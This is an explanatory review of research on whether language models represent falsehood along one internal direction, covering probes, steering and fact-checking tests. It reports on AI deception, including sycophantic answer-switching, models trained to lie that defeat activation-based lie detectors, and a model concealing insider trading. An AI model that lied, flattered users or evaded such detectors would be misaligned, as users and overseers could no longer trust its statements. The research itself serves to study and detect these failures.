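# Do language models have one general concept of misinformation, and how does it compare with safety refusal?

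## What would it take for misinformation to have a single control inside a model?

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting it one fragment at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. Some of what they write is false, sometimes because the model learned an error from its training text and sometimes because a user asked for false text, such as an article claiming that a vaccine alters human DNA.

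People who want less false content can work subject by subject, with one set of fixes for vaccines and another for elections. Reducing it would take less work if a model held falsehood as one internal category, so that developers could turn down a single quantity to get less false output on every subject without changing the rest of the model's behaviour. That quantity would be a single control. Developers also train chatbots to decline requests they consider harmful. This safety refusal is a natural comparison because it covers a wide range of subjects, though researchers dispute whether one mechanism produces it.

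### Falsehoods, misinformation and lies

A falsehood is a statement that is not true, regardless of who makes it or why. Definitions of misinformation vary. *Lawful but Awful* (2025), an article on regulating online speech, uses the word only for false or misleading information without malicious intent. *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans* (2023) prefers an inclusive definition that covers false, partly false and misleading content. The inclusive definition suits language models better because it is unsettled whether models have intentions. Here, misinformation means false or misleading content presented as true, whether or not anyone intends to deceive.

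Whether a statement is a lie depends on the speaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition, in which a liar makes a statement to another person, believes it is false, and intends that person to believe it. For a model, it is easier to leave out intention and replace belief with something measurable. A lie is then a statement that the model presents as a claim and that contradicts what it represents as true. Without the requirement that the statement be presented as a claim, writing fiction could count as lying.

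These definitions can give different answers in ordinary cases. *Why Do Vaccinated People Represent Most COVID-19 Deaths Right Now?* (Cox, Amin and colleagues, 2022) reported that by April 2022 about 6 in 10 American adults dying of COVID-19 were vaccinated. The figure is correct, but PolitiFact, a US fact-checking site, found social media posts that shared a headline about it without the article, one with a caption calling the vaccine "pointless". About 79% of adults had completed their first course of vaccination. If 79% of adults account for 60% of the deaths and the other 21% for 40%, the unvaccinated were dying at roughly two and a half times the rate of the vaccinated. Vaccinated people were also older on average, so the gap should be wider within a single age group.

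A detector of false sentences would not catch that post, and content like it matters a good deal. MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) describes a study estimating that sceptical but unflagged vaccine content on Facebook lowered people's intention to get vaccinated 46 times as much as misinformation flagged by fact-checkers. The flagged items did more damage per view, but far fewer people saw them.

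Fiction causes a different problem. A character in a novel may say that nobody ever landed on the Moon. The sentence is false, but the novelist does not present it as true, so it is neither misinformation nor a lie. A statement can also be true within a story. For example, *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) labels "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" as true.

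People also repeat false claims in order to report or rebut them. Philosophers call this mentioning words, as opposed to using them. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested systems on pairs such as a post calling the mRNA vaccine an experimental gene therapy and a reply that quotes the phrase and says it is wrong. GPT-4, the most accurate system they tried, labelled about 10% of such replies as misinformation. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so that rate is out of date, but any method that relies on a text's wording is prone to the same mistake.

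Finally, a model can produce misinformation without lying. If its training text was out of date, it may represent an old figure as the current one and repeat it. A lie can also turn out to be true. In a Sartre story that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes this is false, but the comrade is there.

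| Case | Falsehood? | Misinformation? | Lie? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A correct figure on vaccinated deaths, offered as evidence against vaccines | No | Yes | No |
| A false line spoken by a character in a novel | Yes | No | No |
| An accurate report that a false rumour is going round | No | No | No |
| A false claim that the model represents as true | Yes | Yes | No |
| A true claim that the model represents as false | No | No | Yes |

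The example of the out-of-date figure shows a limit of any single control for misinformation. An internal quantity can reflect only what the model has learned. It might indicate that the model is unsure, but it cannot flag an error that the model represents as fact, and reducing that quantity will not supply the right answer.

### Declining and answering truthfully

Suppose a user asks for the article about vaccines altering DNA. The model can write it, decline, or explain that mRNA vaccines do not change DNA. Declining and explaining both avoid false statements, but only explaining leaves the user better informed. A model that declined every question about vaccines would score perfectly on a count of false statements, but it would be useless to anyone with such a question. Topic refusal is declining because of the subject, whether or not the request is harmful. Over-refusal is declining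 a request that the model should have answered.

Truthfulness also differs from obedience. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) use "truth" to mean only the truth or falsehood of factual statements, not whether a model answers questions correctly or follows instructions. A model that writes the requested DNA article has followed its instructions. A model may therefore produce less false output because it refuses more, obeys less or is more truthful, and experimenters have to record which.

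### What there is inside a model to control

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) explains how a language model works. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through many layers. At each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small neural network updates each token's list. The model then uses the last token's list at the last layer to compute a probability for every possible next token. An activation is the list for one token at one layer, and in real models it contains thousands of numbers.

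A model computes new activations for each text it processes, but its weights, the numbers that determine how each layer computes, change only in training. In pre-training, developers adjust the weights until the model predicts ordinary text well. Fine-tuning is further training on a chosen set of examples. Post-training is all the training that follows pre-training, including the training that makes the model follow instructions and decline harmful requests.

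Since an activation is a list of numbers, it marks a point in a space with many dimensions, and a property such as truth may vary along a line through that space. Such a line is a direction. One simple way to find it starts with a set of false statements and a set of true ones. Researchers record the activation for each statement at the same layer, average each set, and subtract:

r = (mean activation on false statements) − (mean activation on true statements)

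Marks and Tegmark subtract in the opposite order, which only flips the sign. A probe is a simple classifier that uses an activation to predict whether the property is present. The simplest probe multiplies each number in the activation x by the matching number in r, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold. Researchers often evaluate probes by AUROC, a score where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect separation.

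What r captures depends on the two sets of statements. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that researchers have to use settled, uncontroversial facts, and that among these, the true statements are also the ones that are easy to check online, or that most Westerners believe. A probe can therefore score very well by tracking one of those properties instead of truth.

Steering puts the direction to work. While the model runs, researchers replace each activation x with

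x' = x + αr

where α sets the strength. With r running from true to false, a positive α should push the model towards falsehood and a negative α away from it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same formula for refusal, with r as the difference between average activations on requests the model ought to decline and on harmless ones. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes the attraction of the method: a negative α suppresses a trait without any retraining.

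A direction found this way could still combine several features. To check, researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to reconstruct each activation from a few features, called latents, chosen from a large set. If the direction for falsehood split into some latents that respond only to health and others that respond only to politics, that would be evidence against a single category.

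### A toy example

The numbers that follow are invented. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and that statements about health and politics have these average activations:

| Statements | Average activation | Score along (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| False, health | (1, 0.5) | 2 |
| True, health | (−1, −0.5) | −2 |
| False, politics | (1, −0.5) | 2 |
| True, politics | (−1, 0.5) | −2 |

Subtracting true from false gives the direction (2, 1) for health and (2, −1) for politics. Cosine similarity measures how far two directions agree: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, −1 if they are opposed. Here it is

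(2 × 2 + 1 × (−1)) / (√5 × √5) = 3/5 = 0.6

so the two directions overlap without coinciding. Their average is (2, 0). A probe along (2, 0) gives every false average a score of 2 and every true one a score of −2, and so separates true from false perfectly in both subjects. It looks like a general direction for falsehood.

Suppose that the later layers do not use the first number when they produce text. They pick up the subject from other tokens, and produce false sentences when the second number is positive for health or negative for politics. Steering the average true health statement along (2, 0) with α = 1 moves its activation from (−1, −0.5) to (1, −0.5). The probe now classes it as false, but the model still writes true sentences about health because the second number has not changed.

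Steering along health's own direction takes the same activation to (1, 0.5), and the model writes something false. Applying that health direction to a true statement about politics moves its activation from (−1, 0.5) to (1, 1.5). On politics, a higher second number means truer text, so the direction that produces falsehoods about health makes the model more truthful about politics.

If the later layers used the first number instead, (2, 0) would control both subjects at once. Every entry in the table would be the same, so only intervening on the activations, not probing them, can tell these two models apart. The concern also applies to real models. Ying and colleagues found a general truth direction that probes read well, but it steered the model less well than domain-specific directions did. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reports a probe that told true premises from false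 with 0.77 accuracy, but removing its direction did not restore the right answer in any of 25 cases.

### Four tests of a single control

A single control for false output would have to pass four tests:

1. One readout works across subjects.
2. Changing the quantity changes the output across subjects, in both directions.
3. Other behaviour stays as it was.
4. Training on one subject moves the others.

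The same tests apply to refusal, using declined and answered requests instead of false and true statements. Models can pass each test to a degree.

Requiring one readout is close to what Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity, one of their four criteria for saying a model has something like a belief. The same decoding has to work across subjects, such as the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers. If a direction runs from true to false on one subject and from false to true on another, they count it as two decoding schemes. The stricter test is to build the probe from health statements alone and then try it on political ones. Building it from both is less strict, because averaging can produce a direction like (2, 0) that fits every subject in the mix whether or not the model uses it.

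Changing the output corresponds to another of their criteria, use. They imagine pushing the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and then asking the model what to take out in the rain. If it now recommends a newspaper over an umbrella, that is evidence that it was using the representation. The change has to be able to reduce falsehoods as well as increase them. Almost any crude disturbance makes a model worse at facts, so an increase may only mean that the researchers have damaged the model, while a decrease is much harder to get by accident.

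Whether a model represents a claim as true is separate from whether it writes true sentences. Herrmann and Levinstein observe that accurate beliefs would help a deceiver as much as an honest speaker. Marks and Tegmark intervened on activations so that a model treated false statements as true. Applying the same intervention while a model reads a false rumour could lead it to endorse the rumour. The test therefore has to count false sentences in the model's output, not just measure a shift in some internal score.

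A single control for misinformation must leave other behaviour unchanged, including in the hard cases. With falsehood turned down, the model should still write novels with deluded characters, report rumours as rumours, and answer the questions it answered before. Its answers should also remain coherent. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested steering on a range of personas and traits, and found that the coherence and relevance of answers dropped sharply as steering grew stronger, approaching zero at the largest settings. Since a model that writes gibberish makes no false claims, a reduction in falsehood can be interpreted only alongside a measure of answer quality taken at the same steering strength, α.

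The training test doesn't require access to the model's internals. Researchers can fine-tune a model on false statements about health and check whether it makes more false statements about politics, or train it to be more accurate about health and check whether it makes fewer false political statements. Either result is easy to misinterpret. Fine-tuning changes many weights at once, so errors may spread because the model has picked up a careless style or a habit of giving wrong answers to short questions. If errors don't spread, the training may have led the model to represent the false health claims as true. It can then repeat them without lying, and its handling of politics doesn't have to change.

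## Do models represent falsehood as one internal category?

If a model represents falsehood as one internal category, a probe trained to separate true from false statements on one subject should also work on subjects it wasn't trained on. Researchers have tested this many times since 2023. The probe usually works on short, well-known facts, at least in larger models. It fails on some other kinds of false output, most clearly when a model drops its own answer to agree with a user. Neither the successes nor the failures show whether models have one notion of truth or many, though some groups have concluded from the failures that there are many.

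### Statements with "not" in them

An early probe for telling true statements from false ones did poorly when the statements were negated. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt a probe that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had published earlier that year. They took activations from Meta's LLaMA 30b for seven sets of short statements, on subjects such as animals, companies and scientific facts. After training on the other sets, the probe classified 81 to 83% of the scientific facts correctly, depending on the layer. They then negated facts from the same set, changing "the earth orbits the sun" to "the earth doesn't orbit the sun", and accuracy fell to between 37 and 41%, below the 50% or so expected from guessing. It reached only 53 to 60% after they added the original scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data.

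A score below chance means that the probe labeled negated statements wrongly more often than correctly. It must have been tracking a feature that correlates with truth in plain statements and with falsehood in negated ones. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this feature may be what they call close association. For example, "Beijing" and "China" are closely associated whether a sentence says that Beijing is in China or that it isn't.

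Their own experiments used three sizes of LLaMA-2, Meta's next generation. In the 13-billion-weight model, the direction separating true from false statements about cities was roughly at right angles to the direction for their negations in the middle layers, and the two lined up only in later layers. True and false statements of the forms "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" separated along opposite directions in that model, but along a common direction in the 70-billion-weight model. In both larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons were more than 95% accurate at judging whether a Spanish word had the stated English meaning.

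Marks and Tegmark also checked that the truth probes weren't just detecting likely text. In negated statements, likely text can be false. For example, the 70-billion-parameter model rates France as the most probable country to follow "The city of Paris is not in". Probes built from likely and unlikely text did worse than chance on sets of negated statements, so the truth probes were detecting something other than likelihood.

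Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the trouble with negation by splitting the truth direction in two. They approximate the activation for a statement as

activation ≈ m + t·g + t·p·s

where m is the average for the topic, t is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. The direction g is general: it runs from false to true in both cases. The direction s flips with negation. On plain statements, then, the true average differs from the false one by 2(g + s), and on negated statements by 2(g − s). A probe that has seen only plain statements looks along g + s. How well it does on negated ones depends on

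(g + s)·(g − s) = |g|² − |s|²

If g and s are equally long, true and false negated statements get the same average score, so the probe is useless on them. If s is longer, the probe gets them backwards, which would account for the 37 to 41%. The toy example with the directions (2, 1) and (2, −1) has the same structure, with health and politics in place of plain and negated statements.

Bürger and colleagues used g alone to separate true from false statements of both sorts, with an AUROC of 0.98 in LLaMA3-8B. The direction still worked on topics left out of training, on statements joined by "and" or "or", and on statements in German. They found a similar pair of directions in models from Google and Mistral. A classifier using both directions also detected lies that a model itself produced in realistic scenarios, with 94% accuracy.

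Better models may need less of this correction. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negations. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B, but succeeded on four in Llama-3.1-8B and on all six in the instruction-trained Llama-3.1-70B. Bao and colleagues conclude that Levinstein and Herrmann's results reflected a weakness of the model, not of the probe. Their bar for success was low, though, since any AUROC above 0.5 counted. A more convincing check compared the trained Llama-3.1-8B with a version that had random weights. The probes scored between 0.50 and 0.58 on one topic with random weights, while every probe scored 1.0 on the trained model, so they were finding structure that training had put there.

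*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests one way that learning to predict text could produce such a direction. True statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false ones, so a model that can distinguish the two kinds of text can better predict what comes next. In the paper's experiment, a one-layer model trained on artificial data with this pattern first memorised individual facts, in a few steps, and much later came to separate true from false statements along a line. This mechanism could lead a model to track truth across subjects that appear together in text, but it doesn't guarantee that the resulting direction covers every subject.

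### Two results from 2025 that seem to conflict

Most of this work used one-line statements that researchers wrote for the experiments, but people mostly ask models questions. In 2025, two groups tested whether the truth direction carries over to models' answers, and their conclusions seem incompatible.

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) had models answer questions from seven collections, covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and arithmetic. A second language model marked each answer right or wrong, and the researchers trained probes to predict the mark from the answering model's activation at the end of the answer. Probes trained on any of three general-knowledge collections also worked on the other two, but probes for biology and arithmetic mostly didn't transfer. Training on six collections and testing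 on the seventh didn't fix this, and neither did a more elaborate probe with 16 sub-networks. The researchers conclude that models probably have multiple geometries of truth, which they call irreconcilable.

Bao and colleagues got the opposite impression. They trained probes only on plain and negated statements, then tested them in Llama-3.1-8B on trivia and on exam questions from 57 subjects. The probes carried over to both, and on the exam questions they generally did better than probes trained on exam questions. They were also somewhat useful for filtering out wrong answers. The model answered 55.3% of the trivia questions correctly. When Bao and colleagues kept only the answers the probe classed as true, 80.3% of the total, accuracy rose to 64.1%. By those figures, the filter removed about 35% of the wrong answers and 7% of the right ones.

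The findings conflict partly because the studies use different baselines. Azizian and colleagues compare a transferred probe with one built for the target task, while Bao and colleagues compare it with chance. A transferred probe that scores 0.7 where a specialised one scores 0.9 would look weak in the first comparison but good in the second.

The Azizian experiment also differs in what counts as false. Its wrong answers include mistakes that the model represents as true, so a probe can at best pick up uncertainty. Uncertainty about a half-remembered name may well be represented differently from uncertainty about a long calculation. So the experiment is better evidence against a general signal of being wrong than against a general category of falsehood.

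The word "orthogonal" also overstates how separate the directions are. Azizian and colleagues call two directions near-orthogonal if their cosine similarity is below 0.5. In the model they focus on, activations have 3,584 dimensions, and two random directions would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. Directions with a similarity of 0.3 or 0.4 would therefore overlap substantially and still count as near-orthogonal.

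### A spectrum of truth directions

Ying and colleagues argue that the positive and negative results can both be right. They hypothesize that a model's activations contain some directions that separate true from false in every domain, some that work in only one domain, and many that work in a few. A probe trained on one domain may pick up a mixture of these.

To test this they assembled true and false statements of five types:

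- definitional ("A triangle has three sides")
- empirical ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level")
- logical, about what follows from what
- fictional, about events within a story
- ethical, judging whether an action is wrong

A language model wrote the statements for four of the sets, and the researchers removed bad ones by hand, leaving about 1,200 in each. They adapted the ethical set from an existing collection.

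Ying and colleagues then added two harder cases. The first is sycophantic lying, where a model changes its answer to match the user's. They asked Llama-3.3-70B multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics, then repeated them with a short biography of the user, an expert who favoured a particular option. The model switched to the user's option in 8.5% of cases. The researchers paired each switch with a case that had the same biography and question but in which the user favoured the model's original answer, so the probe can't succeed by detecting the biography.

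In the other case, which the researchers call expectation-inverted lying, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. The user is now asking for false statements, so the researchers label the true ones as lies. That label is debatable, because a true statement here still matches what the model represents as true. This case tests whether probes track literal truth or the user's expectations.

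The main results, all for Llama-3.3-70B after post-training, were as follows.

| Probe learned from | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Any one domain | The same domain | above 0.95 |
| Definitional statements | Empirical statements | 0.99 |
| Any of the five types | Sycophantic or expectation-inverted lying | about 0.55 |
| Sycophantic lying | Definitional statements | 0.60 |
| Expectation-inverted lying | The five types | about 0.28 |

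Probes generally transferred well among the five types, including the fictional set, where "true" means true in the story. What the five types share therefore can't be a simple match with the real world, and may be closer to correctness within the given setting. This is encouraging for a control that must not affect novels. The expectation-inverted probe learned to label true statements as lies, so it tends to reverse the answer on ordinary statements, which is consistent with the 0.28 in the last row.

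Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all their domains together, and it did about as well in each domain as the best individual probe. So a single direction works across all of their domains, even though a probe trained only on facts is nearly useless on sycophancy.

It is less clear what that direction represents. The joint probe has to score a true statement as honest in most domains and as a lie under the instruction to be dishonest, so it can't be detecting literal truth. It was also trained on examples from every domain in the test, so its success is little evidence that it would work in a new one. Ying and colleagues warn that new kinds of deception may escape even a broadly trained detector. Their datasets consist of claims that are clearly true or false. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some models deceive reliably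 with misleading statements that aren't false, which is a different problem for a truth probe.

### What transfer can and cannot show

A failed transfer is weak evidence because a probe has no reason to prefer a general direction to a specific one. If two features both separate true from false in the training data, it will use both. Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose an activation has two numbers, and that:

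- in domain A, true statements average (1, 3) and false ones (−1, −3)
- in domain B, true statements have 1 as their first number and false ones −1, while the second number varies at random around 0 with a standard deviation of 2

The first number is a perfect general truth feature, but a difference-of-averages probe trained on domain A gives the second number three times as much weight. On domain B, the true and false averages then differ by 2 points, while the random variation has a standard deviation of 6. If the variation follows a bell curve, the AUROC is about 0.59, close to what Ying and colleagues found for sycophancy. Training a probe on both domains would reveal the feature they share, but someone who saw only this score might conclude that they have nothing in common.

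Even when a probe transfers successfully, the two domains may share something other than truth. The perfect scores in *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) illustrate this. Nyoma collected honest and lying answers from a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on 12 facts each from geography, science and history. A probe trained on any one subject separated lies from honest answers in each of the other two with an AUROC of 1.0.

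All the lies came from prompts built on one template, which invited the model to play a fiction game, while the honest answers came from short, direct questions. Nyoma acknowledges that a probe that detected only the fiction game would also have scored 1.0 in every combination. The scores by layer fit that explanation. Truth tends to become readable only after some processing, but on the transfer from geography to science the probe scored at least 0.965 at every layer, as one would expect if it were detecting a cue on the surface of the prompt.

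Nyoma also tried other prompts, including one that asked the model to bluff in a game without telling it which false answer to give. Probes tested on both a new type of prompt and a new family of models had an average AUROC of 0.821, so the template probably doesn't explain everything. But prompt length also matters. When Nyoma padded the honest prompts to the length of the lying ones, transfer from Qwen to Microsoft's Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0. Nyoma couldn't tell whether length had produced the original score or the padding had disturbed Phi-3. The study used only small models and a few facts.

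The Ying sycophancy pairs hold the biography and question fixed, which removes the kind of cue that could have produced Nyoma's perfect scores. Transfer from ordinary facts to these pairs was close to chance. Transfer between subjects is good evidence of a shared truth feature only when the true and false examples differ in little besides truth.

### Comparing directions directly

Since scores can mislead in both ways, researchers also compare the directions themselves, but ordinary cosine similarity works badly for this. Ying and colleagues found that it was near zero between truth directions for most pairs of domains, including pairs with excellent transfer.

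The reason is that activations don't vary equally in all directions. In Llama-3.3-70B an activation has 8,192 numbers, but in this data nearly all the variation lies along fewer than 100 directions. A probe's weights along the rest are mostly noise. They have little effect on its scores, but they count fully in the cosine. The remedy is to weight the comparison by how much the test data varies. For probe weights a and b, with Σ the covariance matrix of the test activations (a table of how each pair of numbers varies together), the weighted similarity is

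(a·Σb) / √((a·Σa)(b·Σb))

Suppose an activation has two numbers that vary independently, with variances of 100 and 1, and two probes have weights (1, 3) and (1, −3). The probes' ordinary cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so they look almost opposed. Weighting by variance changes the cosine to (100 − 9)/(100 + 9) ≈ 0.83. Because the first number varies much more, it dominates both probes' scores, and the scores mostly agree.

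Across pairs of domains, the weighted measure accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. This weakens the geometric evidence that models represent truth separately in different domains, because Azizian and colleagues used ordinary cosines and found only a moderate correlation with transfer (0.59).

The 98% figure is less surprising than it looks, because the weighted similarity is exactly the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. The probe built for the test domain sorts that domain almost perfectly, so another probe will do well there to the extent that its scores agree with that probe's. The measure also requires data from the new domain, so developers can't use it to predict whether their detector will work on a kind of falsehood they haven't collected examples of.

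### Removing directions one at a time

Training on everything at once finds general directions. Finding specific ones is harder, because a probe for a single domain will use general features too. Ying and colleagues dealt with this by deleting the general features first. They trained a probe on all domains and then removed its direction from every activation. If v is that direction, scaled to length 1, the removal is

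x' = x − (x·v)v

After this step, the activations no longer varied along v. The researchers then trained a new probe on the modified activations, removed its direction too, and repeated the process.

The first direction had accuracies from 0.85 on logical claims to 1.00 on a scenario in which a model conceals insider trading. The next few directions, each at right angles to all the others, also did well across domains, so the general truth direction is not unique. Deleting or adjusting one leaves others from which a probe, and perhaps the model, can still extract the same information, which complicates the idea of a single control.

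Ying and colleagues removed the general directions, then the directions that several domains share, and trained separate probes on each domain. Most of the resulting directions were accurate in their own domain and near chance elsewhere, so models also have truth information specific to one domain. This information was not visible earlier because the original probes for some domains, such as definitional and empirical statements, transferred to each other almost perfectly.

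In a further experiment, Ying and colleagues erased all the information a linear probe could use to tell true from false in one domain, then retrained probes on the others. Performance in the erased domain fell to chance. The other probes still worked perfectly on their own domains, but now transferred to some domains and failed completely on others. Different pairs of domains evidently rely on different shared directions. The researchers then fitted a simple model of overlapping subspaces to these results. It assigned the most capacity to directions shared by three to six domains, more than to either fully general or fully specific ones.

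On this evidence, Llama-3.3-70B's representation of falsehood is partly shared across domains and partly specific to each. These domains are broad types of truth rather than everyday subjects. Health and politics would both fall mainly under "empirical", where the evidence for sharing is strongest. All of the experiments look only for linear structure, and Ying and colleagues note that a model could also represent truth in ways a linear probe would miss.

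### Sycophantic lying after post-training

Post-training may help explain why models represent sycophantic lies differently from other falsehoods. Ying and colleagues compared chat models with their base models, which have had pre-training but no post-training. Probes trained on the non-ethical types of statement detected sycophantic lying with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but only 0.62 and 0.59, respectively, in the chat versions. The directions for sycophancy and ordinary truth were also more alike in the base models.

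They suggest that post-training moves sycophantic lying away from other falsehoods, and that this might help explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. The first claim has reasonable support for Llama, but for two Qwen models the shift appears only with stronger regularisation, a setting that keeps the probe's weights small. The second claim is a conjecture, since they didn't alter the geometry to see whether sycophancy changed. Post-training can't have created the whole gap, because the base models' score of 0.74 is already well below the near-perfect scores among ordinary facts.

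Sycophancy may belong to a wider pattern in which probes are worse at detecting lying that comes from training than lying on request. *Did You Lie*, an evaluation of four lie detectors, included 13 models that its researchers had trained to lie, and whose written reasoning gave evidence that they believed something other than what they stated. More capable models were easier to catch when they were prompted to lie, but every detector that relied on activations or output probabilities did much worse on the models trained to lie. The researchers conclude that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about when a model is lying. This is a problem for a developer who wants a single control for reducing falsehood in general, because misleading habits that come from training are among the things it would most need to affect.

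### Does the general direction control anything?

To find out whether a model uses these directions, Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B with them. They used 1,024 factual questions from a verified version of SimpleQA, a benchmark of short questions with known answers. For each question they took the correct answer and a wrong one of the same kind, such as another person's name, and measured how strongly the model favoured the correct one:

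log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

They then added a truth direction to the model's computation at one layer and recorded how much this number changed. A positive change means the model favours the right answer more strongly.

The change averaged +0.05 for the domain-specific directions and was −0.07 for the general direction. Both are small. If the logarithms are natural and the model originally gave the correct answer ten times the probability of the wrong one, a change of +0.05 would raise that ratio to about 10.5, and a change of −0.07 would lower it to about 9.3.

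Steering also had most of its effect on questions where the model already strongly favoured the right answer. There, the specific directions added about 0.10 and the general direction subtracted about 0.11. Almost nothing changed on questions where the model favoured the wrong answer. Steering with a specific direction mainly made wrong answers less likely, without making right answers more likely. Steering with the general direction made both more likely, but it raised the probability of wrong answers more.

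Ying and colleagues offer two explanations. The general direction may be a blend of specific ones that helps researchers read the model's activations but that the model doesn't use. Or the comparison may have been unfair, because SimpleQA tests factual knowledge and many of the specific directions come from factual domains, while the general direction also has to cover sycophancy. The sycophancy direction did even more harm than the general one, which supports the second explanation. A general direction built only from factual domains might have done better, and one negative result in one small model at the reported strength doesn't rule that out.

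Nyoma's attempt was no more successful. Adding the lie direction to honest answers produced no plausible lies in eight tries, and at high strength the model wrote incoherent text. Subtracting the direction from lying answers did not restore the truth in any of eight tries.

In contrast to these results, an intervention by Marks and Tegmark worked across subjects. They derived a direction from statements about cities and their negations, then applied it while LLaMA-2 labelled statements about Spanish words TRUE or FALSE. They scored the effect on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means the model labels false statements TRUE with as much confidence as it does true ones, or the reverse. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction scored 0.85 for turning false into true and 0.97 for turning true into false. A direction built from likely and unlikely text, without truth labels, scored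 0.70 and 0.54. Some of the effect may therefore come from how plausible a statement looks, which is closely correlated with whether it is true in this test set.

The difference in tasks probably explains much of the disagreement. Marks and Tegmark changed a model's verdict on a sentence it had already read, using a direction derived from sentences of the same kind. To answer a SimpleQA question, a model has to retrieve a name or a date, and how true or false it rates a finished sentence may matter little for that. Other researchers have had more success steering models toward honesty on different tests, but a direction that changes a model's verdict on a claim may not affect which claims it produces.

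## Can a truth direction recognise real misinformation and reduce it?

Researchers have mostly trained truth probes on simple sentences such as "Beijing is in China". The claims that fact-checkers handle are often misspelled, exaggerated or missing context, and whether they are true may depend on recent events. To use a truth direction against misinformation, a developer needs it to separate true from false claims of this kind, and needs steering along it to change what the model writes.

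Probes can separate true from false statements less well when only the wording changes. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) took true and false statements from four datasets and changed how they were written, for example by adding typos, reordering words or translating them into French and Spanish. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes on the simplest dataset started with an AUROC of at least 0.96, which fell as the altered statements became less like ordinary text. The same decline occurred in all four model families they tested. They trained a new probe for each altered dataset, so the decline didn't come from using a probe on text unlike its training data. The activations themselves separated true from false less cleanly, even for exam questions that the model answered correctly.

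### Claims from fact-checking sites

Barcelos, Parraga and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Fact-Checking*, tried a truth direction on claims that professional fact-checkers had already judged. They used three collections:

- LIAR, about 12,800 short political statements with ratings from PolitiFact
- FACTors, over 118,000 claims from the reports of 39 fact-checking organisations
- AVeriTeC, 4,568 claims on many subjects, each with the web evidence behind the verdict

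They drew 300 claims from each collection, 200 for training and tuning and 100 for testing. They ran the experiment on 11 models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 270 million to 12 billion weights each.

To find the direction, they turned each training claim into two prompts. Both gave the claim, asked whether it was true or false, and filled in an answer. One prompt ended with the letter for "true" and the other with the letter for "false", and the researchers varied at random which letter meant which. They recorded the activation at the last token and averaged over the claims:

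v = (mean activation after answering "true") − (mean activation after answering "false")

They then ran each claim through the model again, this time without the question, and measured how far its activation lay along v. A small neural network learned from the fact-checkers' verdicts to turn that position into a judgment of true or false. For comparison, the researchers simply asked each model whether the claim was true, with and without a few worked examples in the prompt. Averaging their accuracy figures over the 11 models gives:

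| Dataset | Asking the model | Asking with examples | Using the direction | Models where the direction beat both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTors | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 11 of 11 |
| LIAR | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 10 of 11 |
| AVeriTeC | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 5 of 11 |

(The paper's discussion swaps some of the FACTors and LIAR figures, so these averages use its full table of results.) With 100 test claims, an accuracy of 0.7 has a margin of error of about 9 points. The gain on FACTors is too large and too consistent to be noise, but there is no clear gain on AVeriTeC. Barcelos and colleagues attribute this to how AVeriTeC's verdicts were reached, since a document the model has never seen can show that an entirely plausible claim is false. More training claims didn't help on AVeriTeC either, whereas on FACTors, going from 10 claims to 200 raised accuracy in the smaller models from about 60% to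 75%.

The comparison somewhat favours the direction, because its classifier learned from 200 verdicts while the prompts contained a few examples at most. A fairer comparison would be with a classifier trained on the wording of the same 200 claims, but the researchers didn't report one. Without that result, it's hard to know how much of the score reflects truth and how much reflects the tone or topic of the claims that fact-checkers tend to reject.

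The results by model size suggest that the classifier relies on cues of this kind on LIAR. From smallest to largest, the four Gemma models had accuracies of 0.65, 0.63, 0.69 and 0.65. The largest has over 40 times as many weights as the smallest and should know far more about politics, yet it did no better. On AVeriTeC, the same models scored 0.52, 0.57, 0.68 and 0.69, which is closer to what we would expect if the classifier drew on knowledge.

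What v represents is also unclear. Both prompts in a pair contain the same claim, so v contrasts having just answered "true" with having just answered "false", rather than true claims with false ones. The fact-checkers' verdicts are used only later, to train the small network to read the position. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a similar ambiguity, in which a probe fitted while a model gives the answers its prompt prescribes cannot distinguish the truth from the prescribed answer.

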